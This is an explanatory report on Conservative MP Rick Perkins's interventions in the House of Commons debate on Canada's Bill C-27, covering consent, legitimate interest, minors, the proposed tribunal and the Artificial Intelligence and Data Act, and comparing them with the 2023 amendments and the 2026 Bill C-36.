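# Rick Perkins's speeches on Bill C-27 and the call to separate Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

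## What was Bill C-27, and when did Rick Perkins speak on it?

Bill C-27, the Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022, would have replaced Canada's main privacy law for businesses and created the country's first law on artificial intelligence. The Liberal government introduced it in June 2022, but it never passed because it was still before a House of Commons committee when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

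Rick Perkins, a Conservative member of Parliament (MP) from Nova Scotia, argued that Bill C-27 put business interests level with or above individual privacy, and that its AI part was too undeveloped to pass. He gave his one full speech on the bill on 28 November 2022, according to Hansard, the official edited record of debates that the House of Commons (2022) publishes. In 2023, he spoke about it in the House only in short questions and comments.

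### Three acts in one bill

Bill C-27 was an omnibus bill with three parts, each of which would have created a separate act.

Part 1 was the Consumer Privacy Protection Act (CPPA), which set rules for how private organizations collect, use and disclose personal information. It normally required consent but listed exceptions. The most disputed exception, subclause 18(3), would have let an organization use personal information without the person's knowledge or consent for an activity in which it had a "legitimate interest", provided that interest outweighed any potential adverse effect on the person. Brenda Shanahan, a Liberal MP, defended the exception with the example of digital maps. She said a company that photographs every street for a navigation service cannot ask every resident for permission, yet most people find the service useful. She added that the exception would cover only uses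 a person would expect, and that the organization would have to reduce the risks.

The CPPA would also have given people new rights to have their data deleted, to move it from one organization to another, and to ask for a plain-language explanation when an automated system made a decision about them. The cabinet could have exempted organizations from the federal act for their activities in a province that had a substantially similar law, as Quebec did.

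Part 2 would have set up the Personal Information and Data Protection Tribunal. The Privacy Commissioner, the independent officer who investigates complaints, would have gained the power to order a company to stop collecting or using data, but could only have recommended a financial penalty. The tribunal would have decided whether to impose the penalty and how large it should be, and heard appeals against the commissioner's orders. In the debate of 7 March 2023, the Liberal MP Kevin Lamoureux said administrative penalties could reach $10 million or 3 percent of global revenue, whichever was greater (House of Commons, 2023). For the most serious offences, fines could reach $25 million or 5 percent.

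Part 3 was the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA). Its main provisions would have required the people responsible for "high-impact" AI systems to assess and reduce the risks of harm and biased output, monitor whether their measures worked, and publish a description of each system. The minister of innovation, science and industry could have demanded records and ordered audits. AIDA would also have created criminal offences, including using unlawfully obtained personal data to build an AI system. Much of the argument over AIDA was about the bill's decision to leave the criteria for "high-impact" to regulations, the detailed rules that a cabinet or minister makes later without a new vote in Parliament.

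### The old law and the first attempt to replace it

The CPPA was to replace the privacy rules in the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), which came into force in 2001. Ya'ara Saks, a Liberal parliamentary secretary (an MP who assists a minister), told the House that provinces had begun to write their own privacy laws for business, and the federal government wanted a national standard before the rules became a patchwork. It also wanted to keep data moving between Canada and Europe. In 2001 the European Commission recognized PIPEDA as adequate protection under European law, so European companies could send personal data to Canada without extra safeguards. The European Union's stricter General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in 2018, and by late 2022 the EU was reviewing whether Canada still qualified.

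In Canada, the usual complaint was weak enforcement. Alexandre Boulerice of the New Democratic Party (NDP) gave the example of Equifax, the credit-rating company that suffered a large data breach. In 2019 the Privacy Commissioner found that Equifax had failed in its obligations to Canadians, but the case ended in a compliance agreement with no fine or damages. In the United States, the company agreed to pay up to $700 million over the same breach. Brian Masse, also of the NDP, made a similar comparison using Facebook, which American regulators penalized $5 billion while Canada's commissioner had to take the company to court.

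The government had tried once already. Bill C-11, which it introduced in the fall of 2020, contained an earlier version of the CPPA and the tribunal but no AI act. Daniel Therrien, then Privacy Commissioner, told a parliamentary committee that it was "a step back overall from our current law". It lapsed when the 2021 election ended that Parliament. MPs disagreed about why. Ryan Williams, a Conservative, put it down to the election alone, whereas René Villemure of the Bloc Québécois credited the government with listening to its critics and letting a poor bill go. Both can be partly right, since C-27 did come back with changes. It treated minors' information as sensitive, drew a clearer line between data stripped of direct identifiers and data that nobody can trace back to a person, and added the legitimate-interest exception along with the whole of AIDA. (Bill numbers start again with each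 session, so the "Bill C-11" that some MPs attacked in March 2023 was often a different one, on online broadcasting.)

### Champagne's case for the bill

François-Philippe Champagne, the minister of innovation, science and industry, opened the debate on 4 November 2022. Question period split his speech, whose theme was trust, in two (House of Commons, 2022). In 2019 the government had issued a Digital Charter, a list of ten principles for the digital economy, and Champagne presented C-27 as the step that would turn them into law. He said PIPEDA had served the country well but dated from before the iPhone and Facebook.

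He said he was proudest of the bill's protections for children. The bill would protect them indirectly, by classing minors' personal information as sensitive. That would affect what kind of consent a company needed, how strongly it had to guard the data and how long it could keep it. Parents and minors would also have more power to get information deleted.

Champagne described the legitimate-interest exception for business use of data as a narrow answer to a real complaint. Organizations had told the government that they needed room to innovate and that the exceptions in the earlier bill were either too tight or too loose. He compared the new exception to provisions in European and Singaporean law. The NDP's Rachel Blaney raised an early objection to the tribunal because she feared that a government could use its appointees to overturn rulings it disliked. Champagne replied that specialized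 tribunals of this kind were common in Canada and that a party could still take a decision to the Federal Court of Appeal.

He said AIDA would make Canada one of the first countries with a framework for responsible AI, though the European Union had published its own proposal in 2021. He presented the act as deliberately short. It would immediately set firm limits on the most harmful conduct and leave the rest to regulations, which the government could work out with industry and civil society as the technology changed. Finally, he argued that without a modern law Canada could lose its standing under the GDPR, which would hurt small firms that exchange data with European partners. He asked MPs to send the bill to committee before Christmas, but they were still debating it the following spring.

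### What a second-reading vote decides

All of this took place at second reading, when the House debates the principle of a bill and not its wording. Champagne's motion was that the bill "be read the second time and referred to a committee", so a yes vote would approve the bill's principle and send it to a smaller group of MPs, who hear witnesses and amend the text clause by clause. A no vote would defeat the bill. The committee's amendments must stay within the principle and scope the House approved. A bill that clears committee still needs another vote in the House at third reading, then passage by the Senate and royal assent.

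The Liberals had no majority, so they needed support from at least one other party. The NDP and the Bloc Québécois both promised support at this stage but wanted many changes. Mark Gerretsen, a Liberal, repeatedly argued that a committee could fix unclear definitions. Pat Kelly, a Conservative, answered in March 2023 that the bill might have too many holes for a committee to fix. Perkins expected to lose the vote, predicting on 28 November that the Liberals and the NDP would send the bill to committee together, and he was already naming points for the committee to take up.

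### Perkins and his interventions

Perkins represented South Shore—St. Margarets, a coastal riding (electoral district) in Nova Scotia, from 2021 until he lost his seat in the general election of April 2025. During the debate he was the Conservative critic for innovation, science and industry, which made him the opposition's counterpart to Champagne.

His interventions at second reading run as follows. There were at least five on 7 March 2023 alone.

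- 4 November 2022: a question to Champagne on why the bill did not name privacy a fundamental human right.
- 28 November 2022, about 12:40 p.m.: a question to Shanahan on where the bill defined a minor or sensitive information.
- 28 November 2022, about 12:50 p.m.: a question to Saks on why a company should be able to use a person's data without permission.
- 28 November 2022, about 12:55 p.m.: his full speech.
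- 28 November 2022, from about 1:15 p.m.: five replies to other MPs, on the age of a minor, corporate influence, AI, the deletion of data and anonymized data.
- 7 March 2023: a question to Matthew Green of the NDP on the minister's powers under AIDA.
- 7 March 2023: a comment to Lamoureux, who had said that the Conservatives supported the bill.
- 7 March 2023: a comment to his fellow Conservative Brad Redekopp, in which he read out the legitimate-interest clause.
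- 7 March 2023: a question to another Conservative, Bob Zimmer, on implied consent.
- 7 March 2023: a question to the Liberal Chandra Arya, again on the missing definitions of "minor" and "sensitive".
- 28 March 2023: one question or comment.
- 20 April 2023: one question or comment.

Perkins's tone hardened between November and March. On 4 November he told Champagne, "There was not a lot in the speech that I could disagree with", but complained that the bill failed to deliver what the minister had described. By the end of that month he wanted the House to defeat it unless it met certain conditions. In March, correcting Lamoureux, he said, "We are opposing the bill". He added that his party did want the privacy law modernized, and said its main objection was that the bill did not rank personal privacy above business interests.

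Perkins therefore gave his full speech in 2022, and he did not give a second in 2023 because the Standing Orders, the House's written rules, allow a member to speak only once to the same question, apart from narrow exceptions such as correcting a misquotation. Questions and comments after someone else's speech do not count towards that limit. An amendment would have created a new question on which Perkins could have spoken again, but when debate resumed on 7 March 2023, the House was still considering the motion that Champagne had moved in November. Without an amendment or the consent of the House, Perkins could make only short interventions until the bill reached committee, where the limit does not apply.

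In the transcript at openparliament.ca, *House of Commons Hansard #136 of the 44th Parliament, 1st Session*, the speech begins at about 12:55 p.m. and the first question follows at 1:15, which fits the usual twenty-minute slot. Perkins began with how fast the amount of data was growing and how companies such as Facebook and Google had moved from providing a service to watching their users for profit. He then stated his premise, that commercial use of data should come second to personal privacy, and described C-27 as three bills in one. He spent most of his time on the CPPA. He wanted the preamble and the purpose clause to call privacy a fundamental right, then discussed consent, the lack of a definition of sensitive information, legitimate interest, the treatment of minors, and the lack of provisions on data brokers and facial recognition. He spent a few sentences on the tribunal, criticizing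 it as a layer of bureaucracy and arguing that its powers should go to the Privacy Commissioner. He devoted roughly the last quarter of the speech to AIDA, calling for its removal from the bill and objecting to how much it left to the minister. He ended by urging MPs to defeat C-27 unless the House split it, voted on the parts separately and made considerable amendments to the first two.

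## Why did Perkins want privacy named a fundamental right?

Perkins wanted the law to rank a person's privacy above a company's wish to use that person's data, and he thought the words "fundamental right" would achieve this. In his speech of 28 November 2022 (transcript at openparliament.ca), he argued that freedom of thought, freedom of speech and the freedom to be left alone all derive from privacy. What people think, say and choose online leaves data points behind, which Perkins counted as personal information and therefore as part of the right. A free society treats those freedoms as essential, so in his view it should protect the privacy they depend on just as firmly. He did not want to stop companies from using data, and said most Canadians expect that use to improve the services they get, as long as they consent first.

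Privacy protects other freedoms, even if they do not strictly derive from it. Someone who knows that a company keeps every search may stop looking up an illness or a political group. But a fundamental right does not automatically override competing interests. The Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which protects basic rights in the constitution, allows reasonable limits on the rights it lists. The phrase Perkins wanted would have given privacy more weight when balanced against business needs, without deciding the outcome in advance.

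He also noted that legal protection of privacy limits government intrusion. Canadians already have that protection under section 8 of the Charter, which bars unreasonable searches and seizures. Department of Justice Canada describes the section's purpose as protecting people from unreasonable intrusion by the state. Section 8 does not bind companies such as shops or social networks, so people dealing with them depend on ordinary statutes such as the CPPA.

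### Two changes to the wording

The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-27* recognized "the right of privacy of individuals" in clause 5 of the CPPA, the purpose clause, alongside "the need of organizations" to collect, use or disclose personal information for reasonable purposes. The word "fundamental" appeared only in the preamble, which called protecting privacy interests essential to the full enjoyment of fundamental rights and freedoms. The preamble treated privacy as a means to fundamental rights without calling it one, and Perkins dismissed the phrasing as "clever language".

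Perkins's first change would have replaced "of fundamental rights" in the preamble with "as a fundamental right". The new words don't quite fit the sentence's grammar, but they were clearly meant to recognize privacy as a fundamental right. His second change would have added the same recognition to clause 5. He said leaving it only in the preamble "reduces if not eliminates any real legal impact".

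Under Canada's Interpretation Act, courts read a preamble as part of the law and use it to help explain the law's purpose. However, a preamble creates no duties, and a judge can use it to settle an unclear phrase but not to override a clear one. C-27's preamble had a further weakness because it was attached to the omnibus bill, while the CPPA, which would have become a separate act, had no preamble of its own. Anyone reading the CPPA would have found clause 5 but no mention of a fundamental right to privacy.

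Clause 5 mattered because the CPPA left much to judgment. Under clause 12, a company could use personal information only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate, even where it did not need consent. Deciding what was appropriate meant weighing how sensitive the data was, what the company needed, whether a less intrusive method would work at a comparable cost, and whether the loss of privacy was proportionate to the benefits. Clause 5 did not instruct courts to favour privacy when weighing these factors. Perkins was therefore right that the bill gave privacy and business needs equal weight. His stronger claim, that it ranked business needs above privacy, depended on the exceptions to consent.

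### Did Parliament have the power?

Government officials had told Perkins that the bill could not recognize the right in the way he wanted because that would intrude on provincial jurisdiction. Under the constitution, the provinces control property and civil rights, while Parliament regulates trade and commerce. Saks told the House the same day that the CPPA rested on the trade and commerce power. The officials were presumably concerned that a law framed around a general right would look less like a trade law and be easier to challenge.

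Perkins replied that both levels of government already regulate privacy, and that commerce needs federal oversight because it crosses provincial borders. He added that the Privacy Commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, also disagreed with the officials. In his spring 2023 submission on the bill, the first of Dufresne's 15 recommendations was to recognize privacy as a fundamental right.

The government gave way in September 2023, when Champagne told the House industry committee that he would support amendments recognizing a fundamental right to privacy and strengthening protection for children. The bill lapsed before they could become law. No court has ruled on the officials' objection, but the government probably would not have offered the phrase if it still thought the constitution prevented it.

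### Implied consent

Clause 15 of the CPPA normally required express consent before a company collected or used someone's data. A company could rely on implied consent, meaning agreement inferred from the circumstances, only if it could show this was appropriate given the person's reasonable expectations and the sensitivity of the data. PIPEDA already allowed implied consent, but Perkins rejected it entirely. "Either someone gives consent, or they do not," he said. He compared it to negative-option marketing, in which a company treats a customer's silence as agreement to buy.

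He also argued that subclause 15(5), combined with paragraph 18(2)(d), gave businesses "carte blanche" to infer consent for new purposes. The bill's text does not support this. Subclause 18(2) listed business activities for which a company could collect or use data without consent, such as delivering a product the customer requested or keeping its network secure. Paragraph (d) added "any other prescribed activity", meaning one the government adds by regulation, so companies could not add activities themselves. Subclause 15(6) also ruled out implied consent for activities described in subclauses 18(2) and 18(3). Perkins could have objected instead that paragraph (d) let the government expand the list of consent-free activities without a vote in Parliament.

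He had a better case when he said the bill did too little to ensure people understood what they were agreeing to. Under PIPEDA, the older law, consent is valid only if one can reasonably expect the person to understand the nature, purpose and consequences of what the company will do. Perkins asked for this standard in nearly the same words. The CPPA would have required the company to explain its purposes, its methods, the foreseeable consequences, the type of data and any third parties who might receive it, in language its customers could reasonably be expected to understand. That standard applied to the explanation, while PIPEDA's also covers the person's understanding of the consequences.

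### Legitimate interest

Perkins's harshest criticism of the privacy rules was of the legitimate-interest exception in subclause 18(3), which he said would rank a person's interests and fundamental rights below those of the organization that gathered the data. When he asked Saks why a company should have a right to use someone's data without permission, she said the law was needed to "weed out what is not legitimate". She added that people already accept phones that detect when they have bought groceries and where they are, and that the bill would put guardrails around such uses.

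Champagne's defence, that Europe and Singapore had similar provisions, is only partly convincing. In *Third Time's the Charm*, the law firm Blakes likens the 2026 privacy bill's version of the exception to Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR, which also allows organizations to process data for their legitimate interests. But the GDPR lets people object to such processing, and companies must always honour an objection to direct marketing, whereas clause 18 of the CPPA had no opt-out. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, wanted companies to tell people about such uses and let them refuse, according to Tech Newsday's *Proposed privacy law lets personal data be ‘exploited’ by Canadian firms*.

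A shop's loyalty programme shows how the exception would have worked. Suppose a grocery chain records its members' purchases, with their consent, to award points. It now wants to search those records for signs that thieves are spending other people's points. To do this without asking for consent again, it would have to meet these conditions:

1. The chain has a legitimate interest, here preventing theft, that outweighs any potential adverse effect on members.
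2. A reasonable person would expect it to use the data in this way.
3. It does not use the data to influence members' behaviour or decisions.
4. Before it starts, it identifies likely harms, such as freezing an honest member's account, and takes reasonable measures to reduce them. It also meets any further requirements in the regulations.
5. It records its assessment and gives the Privacy Commissioner a copy on request.

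The fraud check would probably meet the conditions. They do not rank the company's interests above the member's, since a large enough harm would rule out the exception. The best support for Perkins's complaint is that the chain would make the first judgment about its own interests, and the commissioner might never ask to see that judgment.

### Would the bill have banned recommendations?

Perkins also made the opposite criticism of subclause 18(3), that it could be too strict. He said retailers had used loyalty data for more than 20 years to suggest products, and gave wine, Netflix shows and songs on Spotify as examples. He said paragraph 18(3)(b), the third condition in the list above, "could now make this service illegal".

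Suppose the grocery chain wants to use its purchase records to recommend a wine. A recommendation is meant to influence a decision, so the chain would not meet the exception's third condition and would have to ask members for consent under the ordinary rule in clause 15. Under subclause 15(7), it could not refuse a points card to people who did not consent, unless it needed to use their data for recommendations in order to run the programme. Clause 18 would not have stopped it from sending recommendations to members who agreed.

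Perkins was therefore wrong that the bill made it illegal to influence people's decisions. His claim also conflicted with the rest of his speech, which demanded express consent for new uses of data. Paragraph 18(3)(b) would have kept the consent requirement for the kind of use he was defending. Retailers still faced a smaller problem, because a shop that had relied on implied consent might have had to ask its existing members again. Implied consent was not allowed for an activity "described in" subclause 18(3), and it is unclear whether a recommendation counts as one.

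Gerretsen spoke next and did not correct him. He said he also liked the suggestions he got from Netflix and Spotify, and cited them to argue that companies needed access to data.

### Minors and sensitive information

Perkins had more success with his objection that the bill defined neither "minor" nor "sensitive". Subclause 2(2) of the CPPA classed minors' personal information as sensitive but left companies to work out which other data needed the same stricter treatment. Perkins wanted the bill to list examples, including data that shows a person's race or ethnicity, religion, sexual orientation or gender identity.

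When Perkins asked Shanahan how the bill defined a minor, she said that was generally up to the provinces. Officials had told him the same, and he objected that companies would have to follow different rules in each province. Gerretsen suggested that the meaning was obvious to a lot of people. Perkins answered that Canadians can drive at 16 and vote at 18 but may have to wait until 19 to drink. He added that he thought American law set the age as low as 13 for the digital economy.

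About half an hour later, Gerretsen conceded the point. He had taken "minor" to mean anyone under 18, but told the House, "That was an assumption I probably should not have made" (continuation of the transcript, openparliament.ca). He said Perkins's answer had shown him why the bill needed a proper definition, and that the committee should study the question.

Perkins exaggerated when he said that only one clause dealt with children. Clause 4 would also have let a parent, guardian or tutor exercise a minor's privacy rights, or the minor do so if capable. But he wanted protection that did not depend on anyone making a request. He pointed to the apps children used for school during the COVID-19 pandemic, and called for the act itself to set rules on age-appropriate consent and on the collection and manipulation of minors' data. In reply to Lindsay Mathyssen of the NDP, he also said that companies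 should not keep minors' data at all. Taken literally, that would make it difficult to run a school app that has to store a pupil's work.

### The dispute over the tribunal

Perkins also wanted the Privacy Commissioner to enforce the right. He said the proposed tribunal would add bureaucracy, could duplicate the commissioner's work, and would take away the right to go to court. His claim about the courts is inconsistent with Champagne's earlier assurance that a party could take a tribunal decision to the Federal Court of Appeal.

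The NDP also distrusted the tribunal. Laurel Collins shared Blaney's fear of political appointees and added that no other privacy regime in the world had a tribunal like it. She too suggested giving the commissioner more power. Masse feared the process would be cumbersome for individuals and companies would have a better chance in a dispute.

Gerretsen argued that without an appeal the bill would give the commissioner too much power. He said the tribunal would keep the commissioner in check and let consumers challenge decisions. This is a good argument for allowing appeals, but courts can hear them too, so it does not show that Canada needed a new tribunal. Perkins's alternative would have let one office investigate companies, rule against them and fine them, though he objected when AIDA gave a minister a similar concentration of powers.

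### What the 2026 privacy bill changed

On 15 June 2026 the Government of Canada (2026) announced Bill C-36, which would replace PIPEDA's privacy rules with a new Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act. Evan Solomon, the minister of artificial intelligence and digital innovation, sponsored it. The bill has no preamble, but its purpose clause recognizes "the fundamental right of privacy of individuals". Perkins had asked for this change to the purpose clause, where he thought it would matter. The table compares his other concerns with the two bills as the government introduced them.

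| Perkins's concern in 2022 | Bill C-27 | Bill C-36 |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy should rank above business needs | Purpose clause names both without ranking them | Same |
| Companies can rely on implied consent | Yes, with limits | Yes, with limits |
| No definition of "sensitive" | None | Information in which a person has a heightened expectation of privacy, with examples |
| No definition of "minor" | None | Uses "child", meaning anyone under 18 |
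| Legitimate-interest exception | Covers collection and use | Covers collection, use and disclosure |
| A tribunal would add bureaucracy | Creates a tribunal | No tribunal, but a new commission |

The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-36* (2026) includes Perkins's wording, but its purpose clause still places organizations' need to use data alongside the right to privacy. The wording therefore did not give privacy the priority he expected. The new definition of "sensitive" covers most of his list, including ethnic origin, religious beliefs and sexual orientation. It does not name gender identity, though its examples are not exhaustive.

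The legitimate-interest exception has moved further from what he wanted. C-27 would have let the grocery chain only collect or use data under the exception, but C-36 would also let it disclose the data to another company. The chain would have to weigh only "reasonably foreseeable" harms, rather than any potential harm as under C-27. But it would have to describe its interest in writing and carry out a privacy impact assessment, a formal study of the risks to the people concerned. A reasonable person would still have to expect the disclosure, and the condition about influencing people's decisions remains.

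The tribunal is gone, but the Privacy Commissioner has not gained its powers. Gowling WLG's *Ottawa tables long-awaited federal privacy reform legislation* (2026) identifies the new regulator as the Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission of Canada. BetaKit reported in *With update to Canada’s privacy laws, feds are building a “super-regulator”* that it would take over the commissioner's authority over private companies. In *Fix Bill C-36*, the digital rights group OpenMedia welcomes the recognition of privacy as a fundamental right but opposes the transfer. It objects that the cabinet would appoint the commission, which would report to Solomon, whose job includes attracting AI investment.

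MPs had not begun to debate C-36 at second reading by late August 2026, according to the Parliament of Canada's *Bill C-36* (2026). Rijo wrote on 19 September in *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns* (2026) that the fall session would decide the bill's fate. If Parliament passes it, it may not take effect until about 2030, according to Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026).

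## Why did he call the AI act underdeveloped?

Perkins thought the government was asking MPs to approve an AI law before deciding what the law would require. In his speech of 28 November 2022, which openparliament.ca transcribes, he called AIDA a "rushed bolt-on" that set no goals and left its central term, "high-impact system", to be defined later. He said the minister would make the rules, investigate, decide who was guilty and punish them. He repeated this objection on 7 March 2023, when he told Matthew Green of the NDP that the minister would be "judge, jury and executioner on artificial intelligence". He also said in the 2022 speech that the penalties would reach developers and university researchers, and that the act would drive AI work out of Canada.

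Perkins said in November that AI "is a valid area to legislate," as long as the bill had a goal and the government consulted people before writing it.

The word "bolt-on" was fair, because AIDA was the only act in the bill without an earlier version in Bill C-11. In the House of Commons on 7 March, Green said the government's digital consultations dated from 2018 and amounted to about 30 discussions, and that it was unclear whether the public had any say on C-27 itself. Boulerice said people in the AI hub in his Montreal riding thought the government was being hasty. Lamoureux answered that there had been a great deal of engagement but gave no figures. Champagne later cited more than 300 meetings about the bill, but the feedback he credited with changing AIDA came after he had introduced it.

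### Goals and definitions

Perkins was wrong that AIDA had no goals. *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27* (Charland, Savoie and van den Berg, 2022), a Library of Parliament guide, lists two. The act was to set common requirements across Canada for designing, developing and using AI systems in international and interprovincial trade, and to prohibit conduct that could seriously harm people or their interests.

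He could have called these goals narrow. AIDA defined harm as physical or psychological harm, property damage or economic loss suffered by an individual. An AI system that floods an election campaign with false stories could mislead a whole country without harming any one person in those ways. The act also dealt with biased output, meaning results that disadvantage people without justification on grounds such as race or sex. It did not define "serious harm".

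Perkins said the act lacked both goals and oversight, and he was closer to the truth about oversight. The minister could name a senior official of his own department as Artificial Intelligence and Data Commissioner and set up an advisory committee, but did not have to do either.

In March Perkins called the bill's definition of AI "vague". The definition, which the law firm AHBL quotes in full, covered any technological system that worked at least partly autonomously and processed data related to human activities using "a genetic algorithm, a neural network, machine learning or another technique". The system also had to generate content or make decisions, recommendations or predictions. The words "or another technique" made it hard to tell AI from ordinary software. A program that ranks job applicants by a fixed formula might have counted as AI. Green, answering Perkins, suggested defining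 systems by what people use them for, because techniques change.

Perkins's best point was that AIDA defined a high-impact system as one that "meets the criteria for a high-impact system that are established in regulations", when no such regulations existed. In a speech recorded on openparliament.ca, Elizabeth May of the Green Party cited this wording as an example of the bill's tautologies.

Suppose a bank used AI to screen loan applications. AIDA would have required it to work out whether the system was high-impact. If so, the bank would have had to control the system's risks, publish a description of it, and tell the minister if it caused, or was likely to cause, material harm. But neither the bank nor the MPs voting on the bill could have learned from the act whether any of these duties applied to the bank.

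Perkins drew a much broader rule from this, that Parliament should never give the minister or the cabinet power to regulate anything the law does not define. Few modern statutes would comply with that rule, since most leave some technical terms to regulations. AIDA was unusual because it did not specify who had to obey its main requirements.

### Was the minister judge, jury and executioner?

Perkins said the bill gave all future law-making power to the minister, "not even to the Governor in Council", which in practice means the cabinet. This was mostly wrong. The cabinet would have made the most important regulations, including those on:

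- the criteria for a high-impact system
- the measures companies had to take against harm and bias
- what counted as "material harm"
- what could justify output that would otherwise count as biased
- administrative penalties.

The minister alone could have made regulations on record-keeping, on what companies published about their systems and when, and on how they reported harm. He would also have had a strong influence on the cabinet's regulations, because ministers usually prepare them, but he would have needed his colleagues' agreement on the most important questions.

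Perkins was right that the minister could investigate. The minister could have demanded the bank's records. If he had reasonable grounds to believe that the bank had broken a requirement, he could have ordered an audit at the bank's expense, then ordered the bank to fix the problems in the audit report. If he had reasonable grounds to believe that a high-impact system posed a serious risk of imminent harm, he could have ordered the bank to stop using it. He could have filed any of these orders in the Federal Court, which would have made them enforceable as court orders. He could also have delegated these powers to the commissioner, but the law firm BLG (2022) points out that he could not have delegated the power to make regulations.

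But the minister could not have found the bank guilty of an offence. That would have required a prosecution in court, where the bank could have defended itself by showing that it had taken reasonable care.

AIDA left nearly the whole scheme of administrative penalties to the cabinet. These are financial penalties that an official or tribunal can impose without a criminal trial. *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice, 2023) reproduces the clause, which let the cabinet decide which breaches would lead to a penalty, how large the penalty could be, who would impose it and how a company could appeal. Unlike the CPPA, AIDA itself set no maximum for these penalties.

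BLG thought the cabinet might give the power to the new commissioner. One official in the minister's department could then have ordered an audit of the bank, decided that it had broken the rules and set the penalty. In that case Perkins's phrase would have been close to the truth, although the bank could still have asked the Federal Court to review the decision. The bill allowed this but did not require it.

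### Fines and prison

AIDA did set the maximum penalties for offences. More serious cases proceed by indictment and less serious ones by summary conviction. The figures in the table come from Charland and colleagues. The maximum for a company is the greater of the two amounts, with the percentage applied to global revenue.

| Offence | Procedure | Company | Individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking AIDA's requirements, or obstructing or misleading the minister or an auditor | Indictment | $10 million or 3% | Fine at the court's discretion |
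| Same | Summary conviction | $5 million or 2% | $50,000 |
| Using personal data known to come from a crime, or releasing a system that causes serious harm or a fraudulent loss | Indictment | $25 million or 5% | Fine at the court's discretion, prison for up to five years less a day, or both |
| Same | Summary conviction | $20 million or 4% | $100,000, prison for up to two years less a day, or both |

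Perkins called the financial and jail penalties "huge" and said they were for "undefined breaches of law". The fines were large, and some would have depended on requirements that the cabinet had not yet written. But he was wrong about prison, which would have been possible only for offences that AIDA itself described and that required a guilty state of mind. A person who released a harmful system, for example, would have had to know that it was likely to cause serious harm, or be reckless about that risk. A bank manager who ignored the rules for high-impact systems could have faced a fine but not jail.

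AIDA's requirements clearly covered developers, because they applied to anyone who designed or developed an AI system in the course of international or interprovincial trade. A professor who built a model only for a journal article would probably not have been covered, but one who developed a product with a company that planned to sell it across Canada might have had to comply. The offence of using illegally obtained data was not limited to trade, so a researcher who trained a model on medical records she knew to be stolen could have gone to prison wherever she worked.

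### Would AI work have left Canada?

Perkins offered no evidence that AIDA would "drive all work on AI out of Canada" to countries with clearer laws. He didn't name any company that planned to leave or any country it might move to. The European Union was preparing a more detailed law, but it was also stricter, so a company that moved there for clearer rules would have had more rules to follow. In a speech published on openparliament.ca, Chandra Arya quoted the policy researcher Maggie Arai, who called AIDA "far less prescriptive than the EU AI Act".

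Boulerice raised a more modest version of the worry, saying that AI professionals in his riding wanted Canada's rules to be compatible with those of its trading partners because a mismatch could make it harder to attract talent. Champagne argued instead in 2023 that investors would avoid Canada if it had no AI law, but he gave no figures either.

### The Azerbaijan remark

Perkins gave his most dramatic example when Jeremy Patzer, a fellow Conservative, asked him to say more about separating AIDA from the rest of the bill. According to the transcript at openparliament.ca, he said that in a conflict in Azerbaijan, AI had chosen all the targets and carried out the bombing "without any human intervention".

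He gave no source or date. He was probably thinking of the 2020 war between Azerbaijan and Armenia over Nagorno-Karabakh, in which Azerbaijan made heavy use of drones. Human operators remotely flew its Turkish-made TB2 drones. Azerbaijan also used Israeli-made Harop munitions, which circle over an area before diving at a target and can home in on radar signals by themselves. Some weapons may therefore have found targets without a person choosing them, but because people flew the TB2s, it is very unlikely that AI chose every target.

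The example also had little to do with the bill. AIDA did not apply to federal government institutions, or to any product, service or activity under the direction or control of the minister of national defence, so it would not have covered a Canadian military targeting system even if the government had supplied every missing definition.

### Should the details go in the act or in regulations?

Other Liberals defended Champagne's decision to leave the details to regulations. On 7 March Arya asked Lamoureux whether writing a definition of AI into the act would make the law inflexible, whereas regulations would let ministers change the rules as the technology advanced. Lamoureux agreed and said allowing for regulation was "by far the best way to go".

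Boulerice had already told him that relying on regulations took "a bit of a leap of faith", and that the act needed clear guidelines for the regulations to follow. When Redekopp asked why the government had not presented the regulations with the bill, Lamoureux said it did not have them ready. He suggested that MPs could use the committee stage to influence them.

The pace of change is a good reason to let the cabinet update a list of high-impact systems, but it does not explain why the bill had no list to begin with. Champagne later told the industry committee that flexibility had allowed PIPEDA to evolve over decades. But PIPEDA's flexibility came from broad principles that Parliament had put in the act, and a business could tell from the start that it had to follow them, whereas under AIDA it would have had to wait for the cabinet to decide which systems were high-impact.

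On 20 April 2023, Michelle Rempel Garner, a Conservative MP from Calgary, argued instead that ChatGPT had made AIDA obsolete. OpenAI had released the chatbot on 30 November 2022, five months after the government introduced the bill and two days after Perkins's speech. Perkins objected that the law was unfinished, a problem the government could have fixed by supplying the missing details. If Rempel Garner was right, those details would not have been enough, because the government had designed the law for an earlier kind of AI.

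AIDA's definition did include systems that generate content, so it would have covered ChatGPT, but it was harder to say whether ChatGPT was high-impact. A regulator can judge the risks of the bank's loan system in advance because it has only one use. People can ask a chatbot for a recipe, legal advice or a medical diagnosis, and AIDA had no separate rules for a system with so many uses. Her argument also helped the government's case for regulations, since a law that one new product can make outdated within months has to be quick to change.

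### The amendments of autumn 2023

By autumn 2023 Champagne had accepted much of the criticism. The House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence* (2023) records that he announced five sets of changes to AIDA on 26 September. Perkins spoke next and asked him to table the text of the amendments at once so that witnesses could comment on it. He said the committee would study the privacy parts first, invited Champagne to return for AIDA, and spent the rest of his opening turn on privacy and the legitimate-interest exception. Champagne said the amendments would normally come after the witnesses, when the committee went through the bill clause by clause. Two days later the committee adopted a motion calling for the draft amendments.

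The full text of the AIDA amendments arrived on 28 November 2023, exactly a year after Perkins's speech. In his department's accompanying letter, Champagne wrote that stakeholders and parliamentarians had asked most consistently for more clarity (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, 2023).

The amendments largely met Perkins's complaint about high-impact systems. A schedule to the act would have listed seven classes of use:

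1. decisions about employment, such as hiring and pay
2. decisions about whether to provide services to a person, at what cost and in what order
3. identifying people from biometric data such as their faces, or assessing their behaviour or state of mind
4. moderating or ranking content on online platforms
5. health care and emergency services
6. decisions by courts and administrative bodies
7. police work.

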